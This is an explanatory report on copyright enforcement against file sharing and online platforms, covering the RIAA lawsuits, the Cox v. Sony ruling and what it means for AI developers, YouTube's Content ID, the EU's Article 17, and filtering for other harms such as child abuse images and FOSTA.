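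BitTorrent eventually stopped depending on a central server. Bram Cohen released it in 2002 as a way to distribute large files lawfully, and he did not advertise it for piracy. It splits a file into pieces that users pass to one another. At first, users found each other through a server called a tracker, which copyright owners could target. Later versions let users' computers do this job too, and in 2009 the Pirate Bay, a Swedish site notorious for pirated films, turned its tracker off. The change also made downloads more reliable, so fear of lawsuits may not have been the only motive.

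### Suing the users

In September 2003 the labels' trade body, the Recording Industry Association of America, began suing people who shared songs. By the time it gave up the mass lawsuits in late 2008, it had taken action against about 35,000 people. Most settled, typically for $3,000 to $5,000.

Only two defendants took their cases to a jury verdict. Jammie Thomas-Rasset, of Minnesota, had three trials over 24 songs, and the juries awarded $222,000, $1.92 million and $1.5 million. An appeals court set the award at $222,000 in 2012. Joel Tenenbaum, a student, lost in 2009 and owed $675,000 for 30 songs. The trial judge cut this to a tenth, but an appeals court restored the full sum.

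An ordinary user's risk of being sued was tiny. With about 7,000 cases a year and nine million people sharing at any moment, the annual odds were probably less than one in a thousand. At $4,000 per settlement, the expected cost of sharing music was about $3 a year. This estimate is rough because the nine million included people outside the US and left out anyone who was offline.

File sharers responded to the threat of lawsuits, at least for a time. Bhattacharjee and colleagues (2006), in *Impact of Legal Threats on Online Music Sharing Activity*, followed more than 2,000 of them through the early lawsuits. Most of the heavy sharers offered fewer files, but plenty of music remained available.

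Two later studies examined new laws in Europe. *Piracy and Music Sales* (Adermon and Liang, 2014) studied a 2009 Swedish law that made it easier for copyright owners to identify file sharers. It found that, relative to Norway and Finland, internet traffic fell by 16% and music sales rose by 36% in the first six months. The effect then almost disappeared, probably because few prosecutions followed. *The Effect of Graduated Response Anti-Piracy Laws on Music Sales* (Danaher and colleagues, 2014) studied a French law that threatened repeat infringers with losing internet access. As the French became aware of the law, iTunes sales there rose by 22.5% for songs and 25% for albums relative to other European countries. The rise was larger for heavily pirated genres such as rap, which makes it more likely that the law was the cause.

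Enforcement against users can raise sales, but the effect in Sweden faded once people saw little sign of punishment. The US lawsuits had the same weakness and were also expensive and unpopular.

### Lawful services and the music itself

The licences that lasted went mostly to companies the labels had not sued. Apple opened its iTunes store in 2003 and sold single songs for 99 cents. Spotify launched in 2008 and offered a large licensed catalogue for a monthly fee or free with advertisements. On the panel published by Rosenblatt and colleagues, Annemarie Bridy, a copyright lawyer at Google, credits Apple's Steve Jobs with persuading the labels to sell single songs at a low price, as Napster's users had wanted. If so, the piracy that the labels had failed to stop did more than their court victories to bring them to a deal. The victories probably also helped by making it hard for unlicensed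 rivals to raise money and grow into stable businesses.

Research suggests that convenient lawful services reduce piracy. *Converting Pirates Without Cannibalizing Purchasers* (Danaher and colleagues, 2010) found that after NBC withdrew its programmes from iTunes in December 2007, piracy of them rose by 11.4% relative to other networks' programmes, while NBC's DVD sales did not change. *Streaming Reaches Flood Stage* (Aguiar and Waldfogel, 2015) found that Spotify displaced piracy but also paid downloads, with one song sale lost for every 137 streams. Those streams brought in about 96 cents and the lost sale would have brought in 82 cents, so the industry's revenue from recordings stayed roughly the same.

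Copyright is meant to encourage new work, so a collapse in the quality of music would have been a serious harm. Waldfogel (2012), in *Copyright Protection, Technological Change, and the Quality of New Products*, measured quality in three ways: how many albums from each year appeared on critics' retrospective lists, how well each year's music kept selling as it aged, and how well it kept getting airplay. None of the measures showed a decline after Napster, and the sales and airplay measures suggested an improvement. Recording and distribution became much cheaper over the same years, which may have made up for lost income. The study cannot show what musicians would have produced if costs had fallen without piracy.

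### Eleven years

Bill Rosenblatt, who moderated the panel, estimates that the law on file sharing took 11 years to settle, from Napster's launch in 1999 to LimeWire's closure in 2010. The law took longer to settle for every other disruptive technology in recorded music that he examined. The estimate depends on the start and end dates chosen. Bridy points out that the labels won an injunction against Napster almost immediately, while Singer counts the years of defeats before the Supreme Court accepted a new legal theory.

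How well the estimate carries over to AI is also uncertain. Bridy argues that file sharing never had a strong fair use defence because it only moved existing works around, whereas generative AI can produce new ones and has thousands of other uses. Google is itself a defendant in AI copyright suits. Bobby Rosenbloum, a lawyer who negotiates music licences for online services, argues instead that file sharing threatened the way music reached listeners, while AI competes with the music.

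### *Cox v. Sony*

After giving up on software companies and individual users, copyright owners turned to internet providers. One was Cox Communications, which has about six million subscribers. Over roughly two years, a company working for Sony and other music owners sent Cox 163,148 notices of infringement on its network. Cox's policy was to warn customers, suspend their accounts and, after 13 notices, consider cutting them off. Sony pointed out that Cox had cut off only 32 subscribers for infringement while disconnecting hundreds of thousands for not paying their bills. Cox replied that its warnings and suspensions had ended 98% of the infringement identified.

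A jury found Cox liable for 10,017 works and awarded $1 billion, or almost $100,000 a work. In 2024 the Fourth Circuit, another federal appeals court, rejected the vicarious claim because Cox earned the same flat fee whatever its customers did. It upheld the contributory claim but threw out the award and ordered a new damages trial, which never took place.

On 25 March 2026, the U.S. Supreme Court ruled unanimously for Cox in *Cox Communications, Inc. v. Sony Music Entertainment*. Justice Thomas, writing for seven justices, limited contributory liability to providers that induce infringement, as Grokster did, or whose service has no substantial lawful use. Knowing about infringement and doing too little to stop it does not make a provider contributorily liable.

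Justice Sotomayor, joined by Justice Jackson, agreed that Cox should win but disagreed with the majority's new limit on liability. Earlier cases had left room for other grounds, such as aiding and abetting, which means knowingly helping someone commit a wrong. She thought Cox was not liable even on that ground, because it knew which connections people had used to infringe but not who had used them. She objected that the majority had made the copyright safe harbour pointless, since a provider with no liability to fear has no reason to meet its conditions, and Cox could now abandon its warnings altogether.

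Legal scholars have also criticised the reasoning. Cotropia and Gibson (2026), in *Getting Online Copyright Right*, say that the majority misdescribed earlier cases and distorted the ordinary meaning of intent. Ochoa (2026), in *U.S. Supreme Court Narrows Secondary Liability in Copyright Law*, concludes that the Court seems to have rejected the older test of knowledge plus material contribution, which Napster had failed.

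If knowledge no longer creates contributory liability after the ruling, a company gains little by designing its service so that it cannot see what users do, and little by monitoring them. Vicarious liability still depends on control and direct profit, because the Court declined to review that part of the case. The majority did count Cox's warnings as evidence that it had not encouraged infringement, which gives companies some reason to keep such policies.

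### What *Cox* means for AI developers

Lyons (2026), in *Sony Loss Strengthens Sony Standard in Cox ISP Copyright Decision*, welcomes the ruling because it protects developers whose users choose to generate infringing stories or pictures, and argues that those users should usually be responsible. *Supreme Court Narrows Secondary Copyright Liability in Cox* (Arnold & Porter, 2026), a law firm's advice to clients, agrees that general-purpose AI tools are now safer from claims over users' infringement, but warns that marketing, design choices and internal messages could still show an intent to encourage it.

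After *Cox*, the New York Times and the Daily News dropped their claim that OpenAI and Microsoft had materially contributed to infringement by ChatGPT's users. In August 2026 the judge refused to let them replace it with new theories against Microsoft, according to ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Judge Stein denies News Plaintiffs leave to add new contributory infringement claim* (2026). Midjourney, which makes an image generator, is fighting similar claims from Disney and Warner Bros. It argues that the studios have not shown that it clearly encouraged infringement, according to MLex's *Midjourney replies, supports of judgment vs. Disney, Warner US copyright claims* (2026).

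Other claims have survived a first challenge. Frankfurt Kurnit's *How Courts Are Starting to Apply Cox* (2026) describes a suit by authors against the chipmaker Nvidia, which offers customers a toolkit for building language models. Nvidia argued that the toolkit was as general-purpose as an internet connection. But the authors had challenged specific scripts in the toolkit, which allegedly did nothing but download and prepare a dataset containing pirated books. In May 2026 the judge found it plausible that the scripts had no lawful use and let the claim proceed.

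A photographer's suit against Twitter also went ahead. Twitter had allegedly ignored more than 100 notices about specific pictures, and the judge contrasted this with Cox's efforts to discourage infringement. That reasoning is hard to reconcile with the Supreme Court's statement that knowing about infringement and failing to act is not enough for liability, so a higher court may not accept it. In both cases the judges had to assume that the allegations were true, so neither ruling establishes that the company did anything wrong.

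*Cox* does not protect a developer that does the copying itself. In June 2026, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California allowed two film companies to continue a suit alleging that Meta downloaded their films with BitTorrent and trained AI models on them (*Order Denying Motion to Dismiss*, 2026).

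## How did YouTube's legal risk turn into licences and automatic filtering?

YouTube opened in 2005 and soon faced the same problem as Napster, because its users were sharing songs and programmes that belonged to record labels and studios. Unlike Napster, it kept the files on its own computers and could delete any of them on request, which gave it a good claim to the Section 512 safe harbour. Google, which bought YouTube in late 2006, could also pay for a long lawsuit. YouTube ended up buying licences and building Content ID, a filter that US law did not require. Content ID automatically compares uploads with the works of several thousand copyright owners.

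### Deals, a lawsuit and a filter

In September 2006 Doug Morris, the head of Universal Music, publicly accused YouTube of infringement and said it owed Universal tens of millions of dollars. A few days later Warner Music made a deal with YouTube. Warner let users watch its videos and use its songs in their own videos in return for a share of the advertising revenue. YouTube also promised a system that would identify songs and report royalties. Universal, Sony BMG and the broadcaster CBS announced deals on 9 October, the day Google agreed to buy YouTube for $1.65 billion in shares. The labels reportedly received small stakes in YouTube just before the sale, worth up to $50 million in total. Google set aside an eighth of the shares it paid for a year to cover possible claims.

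Like Napster, YouTube had little revenue. But the sale gave it something to share, and these labels reached agreements with it without suing.

Viacom, which owned MTV, Comedy Central and the Paramount film studio, could not agree a price. In February 2007 it sent YouTube a notice listing about 100,000 clips, and YouTube had removed nearly all of them by the next working day. Viacom sued for $1 billion in March anyway. It argued that YouTube had no right to the safe harbour because it knew its site was full of unlicensed programmes and wanted them there to draw viewers. Tang (2023), in *Privatizing Copyright*, quotes an estimate that 75–80% of YouTube's streams contained copyrighted material. That figure would also include licensed clips and fair use.

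In June 2007 YouTube began testing automatic video matching with Disney and Time Warner, and in October it opened the system to other copyright owners. Viacom did not seek damages for infringement after early 2008, by which time the filter was running.

The lawsuit depended on what a platform has to know before it loses the safe harbour. In June 2010 Judge Louis Stanton ruled that it was not enough for YouTube to know that infringement was common on the site; it would have had to know about particular clips and leave them up. The federal appeals court in New York agreed in April 2012, but it sent the case back because a jury might find that YouTube's staff had known about particular clips or had deliberately avoided finding out. Stanton ruled for YouTube again in 2013 because Viacom had to show which clips YouTube had known about and could not. YouTube had also accused Viacom of hiring marketing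 agencies to secretly upload Viacom's own clips, which would have made it harder to tell pirated clips from authorised ones. The companies settled in March 2014, shortly before a second appeal hearing, reportedly without any payment.

### Why build a filter that the law did not require?

In *Internet Safe Harbors and the Transformation of Copyright Law*, Sag (2017) considers several reasons why YouTube might have done more than Section 512 required.

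One explanation is fear of losing in court. Viacom was asking for well over half of what Google had paid for YouTube, and nobody knew how judges would interpret the safe harbour. Sag thinks the suit spurred the development of Content ID, and that Viacom therefore gained something despite losing its legal argument. But YouTube had promised Warner an identification system six months before Viacom sued, and Tang dates YouTube's first licence talks with large copyright owners to 2006. Viacom's suit may have sped up the project, but the record labels' earlier threats more likely prompted it.

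Another explanation, which Sag credits to the law professor Justin Hughes, is that Google wanted to sell targeted advertising. A company that tracks who watches which video will find it hard to tell a court that it doesn't know what is on its site. Filtering also gave YouTube something to offer in licence negotiations and spared both sides some of the work of sending and answering bulk notices.

The threat of legislation may have mattered too. In 2011 and 2012 Google helped defeat two bills in Congress that would have given platforms new duties to police copyright. It adopted many similar measures voluntarily, and platforms have reason to prefer designing their own filter to having Congress impose one.

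If YouTube had paid copyright owners only for protection from lawsuits, its payments should have fallen after it won in court. Instead, its cumulative payments through Content ID grew from about $2 billion in 2016 to more than $12 billion by the end of 2024. The threat of liability probably got YouTube to start paying, but by then it was also buying a catalogue it could sell advertising alongside.

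### What happens to an upload

1. An owner gives YouTube a reference file, which is a copy of the recording or film. The owner also lists the countries where it holds the rights and chooses what should happen to matching videos. YouTube does not ask when the copyright expires.
2. YouTube computes a fingerprint of the file. An ordinary digital checksum changes completely if one detail of a file changes, so the fingerprint has to rely on features that survive compression and background noise. In tests by Google engineers of a similar music system, it recognised about 90% of degraded ten-second snippets and 99.7% of full tracks.
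3. YouTube compares each new upload with the stored fingerprints. For music, it looks first for the same recording and then, if it finds none, for the same melody, which catches cover versions. One video can attract several claims.
4. The system applies the owner's choice. It can block the video, track its audience, or leave it up and send the owner advertising revenue.
5. The uploader can accept the claim, cut out the disputed part or dispute the claim. Rijo (2026), in *YouTube gives creators 4 AI tracks to clear music copyright claims*, reports that uploaders outside the European Economic Area can now also replace a claimed song with an AI-generated instrumental.
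6. A dispute goes to the claimant, who has 30 days to release the claim or reinstate it. If the claimant doesn't answer, the claim lapses.
7. If the claimant reinstates the claim, the uploader can appeal. The claimant then has seven days to give up or send a formal takedown request under Section 512. Until September 2022 it had 30.
8. A valid takedown request removes the video and puts a "strike" on the uploader's account, and three strikes close the account. The uploader can answer with a counter-notification, a legal statement that the removal was wrong. If the claimant doesn't go to court within ten working days, YouTube restores the video.

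YouTube holds the advertising revenue during a dispute and pays it to the winner. An uploader who is right may still wait about seven weeks if the claimant takes all the time it is allowed. YouTube does not decide who owns a work or whether a use is fair, so a court is the first neutral decision-maker in the process.

Sag illustrates these steps with *Buffy vs Edward*, a six-minute remix that Jonathan McIntosh posted in 2009. In it, the heroine of *Buffy the Vampire Slayer* rejects the vampire from the *Twilight* films. The remix criticises the films for romanticising stalking, and law teachers use it as an example of fair use. In October 2012 the studio Lionsgate claimed the video through Content ID, and YouTube began showing adverts for a department store's autumn fashions on it, although McIntosh had made it without commercial aims.

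McIntosh disputed the claim, and Lionsgate quickly reinstated it. He hired a lawyer and appealed, and after almost two months Lionsgate dropped it. But Lionsgate had also made a second claim, over the pictures alone. When McIntosh disputed that one and appealed, Lionsgate had the video removed. YouTube gave him a strike and locked him out of his account until he attended its online "copyright school" and passed a test on fair use. The remix came back only after he filed a counter-notification.

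### The published figures

YouTube has published reports on its copyright tools since 2021. TorrentFreak's *YouTube Processed 2.5 Billion Content ID Copyright Claims in 2025* summarises the latest. The figure for automation comes from YouTube's report on the second half of 2023.

| Measure | Figure for 2025 unless stated |
|---|---|
| Content ID claims | 2,502,941,368, up 14% on 2024 |
| Content ID's share of all copyright actions on YouTube | 99.48% |
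| Owners with access to Content ID | 7,626, of whom 4,454 used it |
| Claims made automatically | 99.63% (second half of 2023) |
| Claims where the owner chose to take revenue | More than 90% |
| Claims that uploaders disputed | 12,840,608, or 0.51% |
| Disputes that uploaders won | 67.42% |
| Appeals that uploaders won | 75% |
| Claims that ended with YouTube restoring the video unless the owner sued | 10,698, of which fewer than 1% led to a lawsuit |
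| Total paid to owners | More than $12 billion by December 2024 |

YouTube presents the low dispute rate as a sign that the system works, but the rate would measure errors only if uploaders disputed every wrong claim and no correct ones. Uploaders won about 8.7 million disputes in 2025, or 0.35% of all claims. Assuming for simplicity that they win only when the claim was wrong, the published numbers are consistent with 3.5% of claims being wrong if uploaders dispute one wrong claim in ten, and with 17% if they dispute one in fifty.

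People have good reasons not to dispute a wrong claim. Many don't know what copyright law allows, and a small channel may lose only a few cents of revenue. The dispute goes to the company that made the claim, and a user who keeps contesting it risks a strike. Of the uploaders whose disputes failed in the second half of 2023, 94% did not appeal. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a US digital rights group, adds that video makers can't protest by leaving, because YouTube has no real rival.

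The win rate is also hard to interpret. Uploaders win if the claimant doesn't respond within 30 days, which may happen because the claim was wrong or because a few views aren't worth the trouble. In 29 disputes that Berkowitz (2023) examined, claimants released eight claims and let the other 21 lapse. The first published figures show that uploaders win millions of disputes. Keller (2021), in *YouTube Copyright Transparency Report*, read them as proof that overblocking is real, but most claims redirect revenue without blocking anything.

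### How claims go wrong

Some errors come from the matching itself. The label EMI once claimed an hour-long video of a purring cat because Content ID wrongly matched the purring to one of its songs. More often, the match is correct but the claimant has no rights to the material. In 2012, Scripps registered a news broadcast that included NASA's public-domain footage of a rover landing on Mars, and Content ID then blocked NASA's own video. In 2016, the cartoon *Family Guy* used a YouTube clip of an old video game, and Content ID took down the original clip after the episode aired.

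Other claims look like fraud. Novaknown's *YouTube Pulled a Musician's Song on an AI Content Mill's Automated Claim* (2026) describes how a company that fills YouTube with AI-generated loops used an automated tool to claim musician Samantha Shokin's five-year-old recording of a 19th-century Bulgarian folk song that nobody owns. YouTube removed the video, gave Shokin a strike and rejected two appeals. The company dropped its claim within minutes of a reporter's email. The strike suggests a formal takedown request, which anyone can file, rather than an ordinary Content ID claim. YouTube says it restricts Content ID because of such abuse, since one bad reference file can affect thousands of videos.

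To measure Content ID's errors, Arnórsson, Bechtold and colleagues (2026), in the preliminary draft *Platform Governance and Automated Enforcement*, set music to blank screens and privately uploaded the videos, whose legal status they already knew. One sample contained 790 recordings of old classical music that nobody should have been able to claim, because the copyright in the compositions had expired and the performances carried free licences that YouTube's rules exclude from Content ID. Owners claimed 359 of them, or 45%. The claims named the right composition 93% of the time but always the wrong recording. For example, a 1960s performance of Bach might be mistaken for another artist's 2010 recording.

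Another sample contained 4,000 excerpts from modern copyrighted recordings. Content ID claimed only 55% of them, but it identified the right work in 98% of its claims. It caught about 90% of the recordings from the three major labels and about 50% of the rest. Exclusion may not explain the whole gap, because some small labels may not want to take part and others reach Content ID through distributors that charge a fee. Still, we would expect such a gap if a filter mainly protects owners who can sue or bargain for it.

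The 45% is not an error rate for YouTube as a whole, because many performances of the same classical piece sound alike and are unusually hard to tell apart, unlike most uploads. The audit also left out fair use, where an automatic system is likely to do worst because it has to judge whether a clip serves as criticism or parody.

Earlier research counted removals. Gray and Suzor (2020), in *Playing with machines*, used machine learning to study copyright enforcement across 76.7 million YouTube videos. Data on removals leave out the much larger number of claims that keep a video up and redirect its revenue.

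### Private rules

Sag calls systems such as Content ID "DMCA-plus" because they go beyond what the Digital Millennium Copyright Act requires of platforms. By 2017 Facebook, SoundCloud, Twitch, Vimeo and Dropbox also used automatic matching, and Facebook later signed licences with all three major labels. The contracts behind such systems are confidential.

Tang studied a leaked contract, a standard agreement that Facebook offered to independent music publishers in 2018. Facebook paid a lump sum, however often people used the songs. Publishers could have a video blocked if a songwriter had a genuine objection to it. US copyright law gives a comparable power only to the makers of certain paintings, prints, sculptures and photographs, and Congress had considered and rejected a wider one. The contract did not mention fair use.

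Tang gives the example of a film that played a few seconds of John Lennon's *Imagine* to criticise its message. Lennon's heirs sued, and in 2008 a judge refused to stop the film because the excerpt was probably fair use. If the same scene had appeared only on Facebook under these terms, the heirs could have had it removed by objecting.

The statute gives users more protection than Content ID does, at least on paper. In 2007 Universal had YouTube remove a 29-second home video in which Stephanie Lenz's children danced to a Prince song. Lenz sued, and a federal appeals court held that a copyright owner must consider fair use before sending a takedown notice. A Content ID claim isn't a takedown notice, so the owner can ignore fair use until the final stage of a dispute. The statute's protection is also weak, because an owner who sincerely misjudges fair use is not liable.

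Secrecy makes these rules hard to challenge. The Facebook contract barred publishers from revealing its existence or any data produced under it. By contrast, many takedown notices end up in a public archive. Researchers led by Jennifer Urban, a law professor at Berkeley, used that archive to find that 4.2% of notices in their sample were fundamentally flawed and another 28.4% were questionable. Nobody outside the companies can run the same check on private blocks. Users often can't tell whether a copyright owner or the platform removed their video, so they don't know whom to complain to. Songwriters have a similar problem, because the Facebook contract set out no procedure for passing the money on to them.

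One leaked contract may not be typical, but large labels and publishers usually insist on terms at least as good as anyone else's, and Tang infers that they obtained similar or greater powers.

### Does the safe harbour make licences too cheap?

Record companies instead complain that Section 512 lets platforms underpay them. They call the result the "value gap" and point out that YouTube has paid them less per play than subscription services such as Spotify. A label that rejects Spotify's terms can keep its music off Spotify, but if it rejects YouTube's terms, users will upload the songs anyway, and the label has to find and report the uploads one by one.

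In the earlier licensing example, an even chance of winning $40 million let the owner hold out for a fee of at least $15 million. If the safe harbour cuts that chance to one in ten, the owner would win an average of $4 million but spend $5 million on the suit, so it cannot credibly threaten to sue. The platform may still pay for official videos or good relations, but not for protection from a lawsuit.

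An owner's main alternative to a licence is to police the site. Don Henley of the Eagles told a Senate committee in 2020 that Universal had 60 people dealing with platforms all day, who filed 200 to 500 claims a week for his music and the band's. The cost of this work weakens the owner's position in licence negotiations.

The $12 billion YouTube has paid shows that the safe harbour did not stop it from licensing, but does not show how much it would have paid without that protection. Some scholars would keep the protection only for platforms that use the best available filter. This would give copyright owners more bargaining power, but it would also raise the cost of starting a platform.

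### Winning and failing

Veoh, a video site in San Diego, did much of what copyright owners wanted. It removed files on notice and blocked exact copies of anything it had removed. In 2007 it began using a commercial fingerprinting service, and when it ran its older videos through the service, it deleted more than 60,000 of them. Universal Music still sued Veoh that September, and also sued three of its investors.

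The judge dismissed the claims against the investors and in September 2009 ruled that the safe harbour protected Veoh. Veoh filed for bankruptcy in February 2010. An appeals court upheld its victory in 2011 and again, after a rehearing, in 2013, by which time Veoh was out of business. The courts did not make Universal pay Veoh's legal fees.

Veoh's founder, Dmitry Shapiro, blamed its failure on both the distraction of the legal battles and the recession, and the company was also competing with YouTube. But the costs of such a case can be ruinous by themselves. Google reportedly spent about $100 million defending YouTube against Viacom, while Veoh had raised only about $70 million from investors in total. A small platform can be certain of winning and still be better off buying a licence, or have to close because it can't afford either a licence or a legal defence.

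### Europe writes it into law

In April 2019 the EU adopted a copyright directive whose Article 17 made much of this private practice compulsory. Until then EU law, like Section 512, had protected services that removed infringing files on notice. Under Article 17, a platform whose business depends on large amounts of user uploads is itself responsible when it shows an unlicensed work. It escapes liability only if it meets these conditions:

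- it made its best efforts to get a licence;
- it made its best efforts to keep out particular works that owners had told it about;
- it removed infringing files promptly on notice and tried to stop them from coming back.

The text does not mention filters and states that platforms need not monitor everything, but filtering is the only practical way for a large platform to meet the second condition. While the text was going through the legislative process, Jacques and Garstka (2019) argued in *Automated anti-piracy systems* that lawmakers needed more evidence about the effects of automatic enforcement, including on cultural diversity.

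EFF warns that compulsory filters would secure YouTube's dominance, because no rival could afford to build such a system and match YouTube's payments to copyright owners. YouTube claims to have spent hundreds of millions of dollars on its copyright tools. But Article 17 has lighter rules for platforms that have been available in the EU for less than three years and have an annual turnover below €10 million. After three years the full duties apply, although what counts as best efforts depends partly on a platform's size and the cost of the tools.

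Article 17 also gives users rights that Content ID had not guaranteed. Platforms must not block lawful uploads, including quotations, criticism, parody and pastiche. Copyright owners have to justify a request to block a disputed video, a person has to review the decision, and users must have access to an independent body that can settle the dispute.

Poland asked the EU's Court of Justice to strike out the filtering duty as a breach of free expression. The court refused in April 2022, but it accepted that Article 17 in effect requires platforms to screen uploads before publication. It ruled that a filter is incompatible with freedom of expression if it cannot adequately tell lawful uploads from unlawful ones. It also ruled that platforms don't have to block a video if they would need to make their own legal assessment to know that it infringes.

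Germany had already turned a similar idea into a numerical rule. Its law presumes that certain short excerpts, including up to 15 seconds of music or film, are lawful if they make up less than half of the original work and the user combines them with other material. The platform must normally keep such a video up during a dispute, and it pays the owner for the use.

These safeguards mostly concern blocking. Grosse Ruse-Khan notes in *Automated Copyright Enforcement Online* that debates about platform liability have focused on blocked videos and paid less attention to claims that take a video's revenue. Such claims make up more than 90% of all Content ID claims. If a copyright owner wrongly claims the income from a lawful parody, the video stays online, so the ban on blocking lawful uploads seems to do little for the parody's maker.

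## Why did platforms filter for copyright more than for other harms?

A record label can give YouTube a song and have Content ID check every later upload against it. Someone defamed or threatened in a video can only report each copy. The label can also sue a platform that ignores its complaints, while Section 230 usually blocks the other person's claim against the platform. This difference in liability may explain why platforms built better tools for copyright, but the complaints differ in other ways too, and platforms also match uploads against known child abuse images for reasons unrelated to copyright.

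### The same platform under two laws

Congress passed Section 230 after a New York court treated the online service Prodigy as the publisher of its users' messages, partly because Prodigy removed some of them. The law let services moderate as much or as little as they liked. Kenneth Zeran's case shows how this could hurt victims. In 1995, days after the Oklahoma City bombing, someone posted advertisements on AOL for T-shirts that joked about the attack, and gave Zeran's phone number. He received many abusive calls, including death threats, and repeatedly asked AOL to remove the posts. He later sued AOL over its delay, but the Fourth Circuit ruled in 1997 that Section 230 protected the company even though it knew about the posts.

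Platforms respond much faster to copyright claimants than to people reporting other harms. Sag describes how YouTube took down several of John McCain's advertisements during the 2008 presidential campaign because of dubious copyright claims over snippets of debate footage. McCain had a good fair use argument but no one to hear it, and the advertisements stayed down for ten days.

Qiwei and colleagues (2024), in *Reporting Non-Consensual Intimate Media*, generated 50 nude pictures of people who don't exist, posted them on X (formerly Twitter), and reported half as copyright infringement and half as nudity shared without consent. X removed all 25 pictures in the copyright group within 25 hours, but more than three weeks later it had removed none of the others.

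Both groups contained the same sort of picture on the same platform, so the nature of the material can't explain the result. The threat of damages is the simpler explanation, though a company might also trust copyright reports more because the law requires claimants to make formal legal statements. The audit covered only one platform, but its result fits what victims had already worked out. Those who took the intimate picture themselves own the copyright and can send a copyright notice, while those whose former partner took it usually can't.

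Section 512 doesn't require platforms to search for infringing material, so the legal difference explains quick removal on request better than it explains filters like Content ID.

### Explanations other than liability

Copyright filters such as YouTube's Content ID compare uploads with reference copies. A song has a master recording, but a false accusation can take any wording, and software can't tell from the words alone that it is false. Even perfect liability for defamation would not produce a similar filter.

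The copyright owners who use Content ID are also few and well organised, while millions of people suffer harassment, and each complains about something different. Copyright owners will often accept a share of the advertising revenue, whereas a person whose home address appears in a video wants it removed.

Platforms also filter for other harms when they have a business reason to. They block enormous amounts of spam without any threat of a lawsuit, because spam drives users away. Facebook reported that its software had found 97% of the hate speech it removed in late 2020 before a user complained, up from 24% three years earlier. Section 230 protected Facebook from liability in the US throughout, so the increase more likely came from pressure by advertisers and European governments. But the 97% leaves out hate speech that Facebook never removed, and internal estimates leaked in 2021 put the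 share of hate speech on which Facebook acted at 3–5%.

So copyright owners have something more unusual than automatic filtering, which is control over the filter.

| Material | Can software match it to a known file? | Risk to a US platform that ignores a report | Who presses the platform | Usual tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Songs and films | Yes | Damages and loss of the safe harbour | Labels and studios | Fingerprinting, often with shared revenue |
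| Child abuse images | Yes, if someone has already identified them | Fines and possible prosecution | Police and child protection bodies | Shared databases |
| Intimate images, before 2025 | Yes, if the victim supplies a copy | Very little | Individual victims and small charities | Report forms, with voluntary matching on some platforms |
| Defamation and harassment | Rarely | Very little | Individual victims | Report forms and software that guesses from the wording |

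### Child abuse images

Microsoft and Hany Farid, a computer scientist then at Dartmouth College, developed the best-known matching tool, PhotoDNA, in 2009. It converts a picture to black and white, shrinks it to a standard size, divides it into a grid and records how the brightness changes within each square. The resulting code, called a hash, barely changes if someone resizes or slightly edits the picture. The National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), the US clearing house for reports of child sexual abuse images, shares hashes of known images with platforms, which can then search for the images without holding copies. The tool can't recognise a picture that nobody has reported before.

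Platforms filter for child sexual abuse images, which no one licenses, so they don't need revenue to share before they will build a filter. They don't need private lawsuits either, because courts have generally read Section 230 as blocking victims' claims against platforms. But Section 230 doesn't apply to federal criminal law, and knowingly possessing the images is a crime. A provider that learns of one must report it to NCMEC, and a large provider that knowingly fails to do so faces a fine of up to $850,000 the first time and up to $1 million after that.

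Child abuse images are an imperfect control because the law treats them much like copyright. In both cases, a platform has no duty to search but runs a legal risk if it ignores what it knows. Platforms face no such risk for defamation, and they faced none for intimate images before 2025.

Companies subject to the same law also file very different numbers of reports, which shows how much the law leaves to each company. In 2023 Facebook and Instagram together sent NCMEC about 29 million reports, Google about 1.5 million, and Apple 267. Differences between the services, such as Facebook's far greater public sharing, can hardly explain the whole gap. In 2021 Apple announced a plan to check photos being uploaded to its cloud storage, but dropped it after privacy advocates objected.

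Congress can't easily close the gap by ordering every platform to search. The Fourth Amendment restricts warrantless government searches, and courts have let prosecutors use what platforms find largely because the platforms search voluntarily. In 2025 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, settled with Aylo, the owner of Pornhub, over the company's failure to block such images. The legal scholar Riana Pfefferkorn argues in Techdirt's *The Trump FTC’s War On Porn Just Ensured That Accused CSAM Offenders* (2025) that the settlement endangers prosecutions, because a defendant can now argue that a company under a government order searches on the government's behalf.

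Intimate images shared without consent are a better test of what happens without liability. PhotoDNA could have matched them from 2009, since victims often have a copy to match against. Facebook began a small pilot in 2017, and StopNCII opened in December 2021, about 12 years after the technology became available. StopNCII lets victims create a hash on their own device and send it to platforms that have volunteered to take part. The delay fits the liability explanation, but these victims also lacked an organisation with a record label's resources, and this history isn't enough to separate the two explanations.

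### FOSTA

In 2018 Congress narrowed Section 230 for the first time, with a law known as FOSTA. The law made it a federal crime to run a website with intent to promote or facilitate prostitution. It also let states prosecute, and victims sue, over certain conduct that amounts to sex trafficking.

Craigslist closed its US personal advertisements within days of the Senate's vote, and Reddit banned several forums related to sex work. Craigslist's decision fits the earlier theory. The advertisements were free, so Craigslist had no revenue from them to weigh against the legal risk, and it had no cheap way to identify those placed by traffickers. A filter that caught most of the traffickers' advertisements would still have left it exposed to prosecution over the rest.

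The government seized Backpage, the largest site for sex advertisements, five days before the president signed FOSTA. Prosecutors used older statutes, so FOSTA did not cause the closure, but the effects of the two events are often hard to separate in studies of what followed.

The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, reviewed the law in June 2021. It found that prosecutors had charged the new crime only once, partly because they had already succeeded with older laws against racketeering and money laundering. No victim had yet won damages under the new provision. Sites had moved abroad, and buyers and sellers had scattered across other platforms, which made it harder for the police to gather evidence.

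Courts then read the exception narrowly. In 2022 the Ninth Circuit rejected a suit against Reddit by victims, and parents of victims, whose abuse appeared in pictures on the site. It held that victims must show that the website itself knowingly took part in trafficking, so failing to remove the pictures was not enough. However, an appeals court in Chicago allowed a victim to sue Salesforce for selling business software to Backpage.

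Much of the harm fell on sex workers. In *Erased*, Blunt and Wolf (2020) surveyed 98 people who did sex work online, and 72% reported greater economic insecurity after FOSTA and the loss of Backpage. About a third reported more violence from clients. Many had used the sites to screen clients before meeting them. The sample is small, and people hurt by the changes may have been more likely to respond, but losing these sites could plausibly have had these effects, and the Government Accountability Office's findings are consistent with them. Any fall in trafficking is hard to detect because nobody has a reliable count of victims.

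### The Take It Down Act

The Take It Down Act of May 2025 follows the method of copyright law much more closely. It criminalized publishing intimate images, including realistic fakes, without consent, and gave platforms a year to set up a way to report them. A platform must now remove an image within 48 hours of a valid request and make reasonable efforts to remove identical copies.

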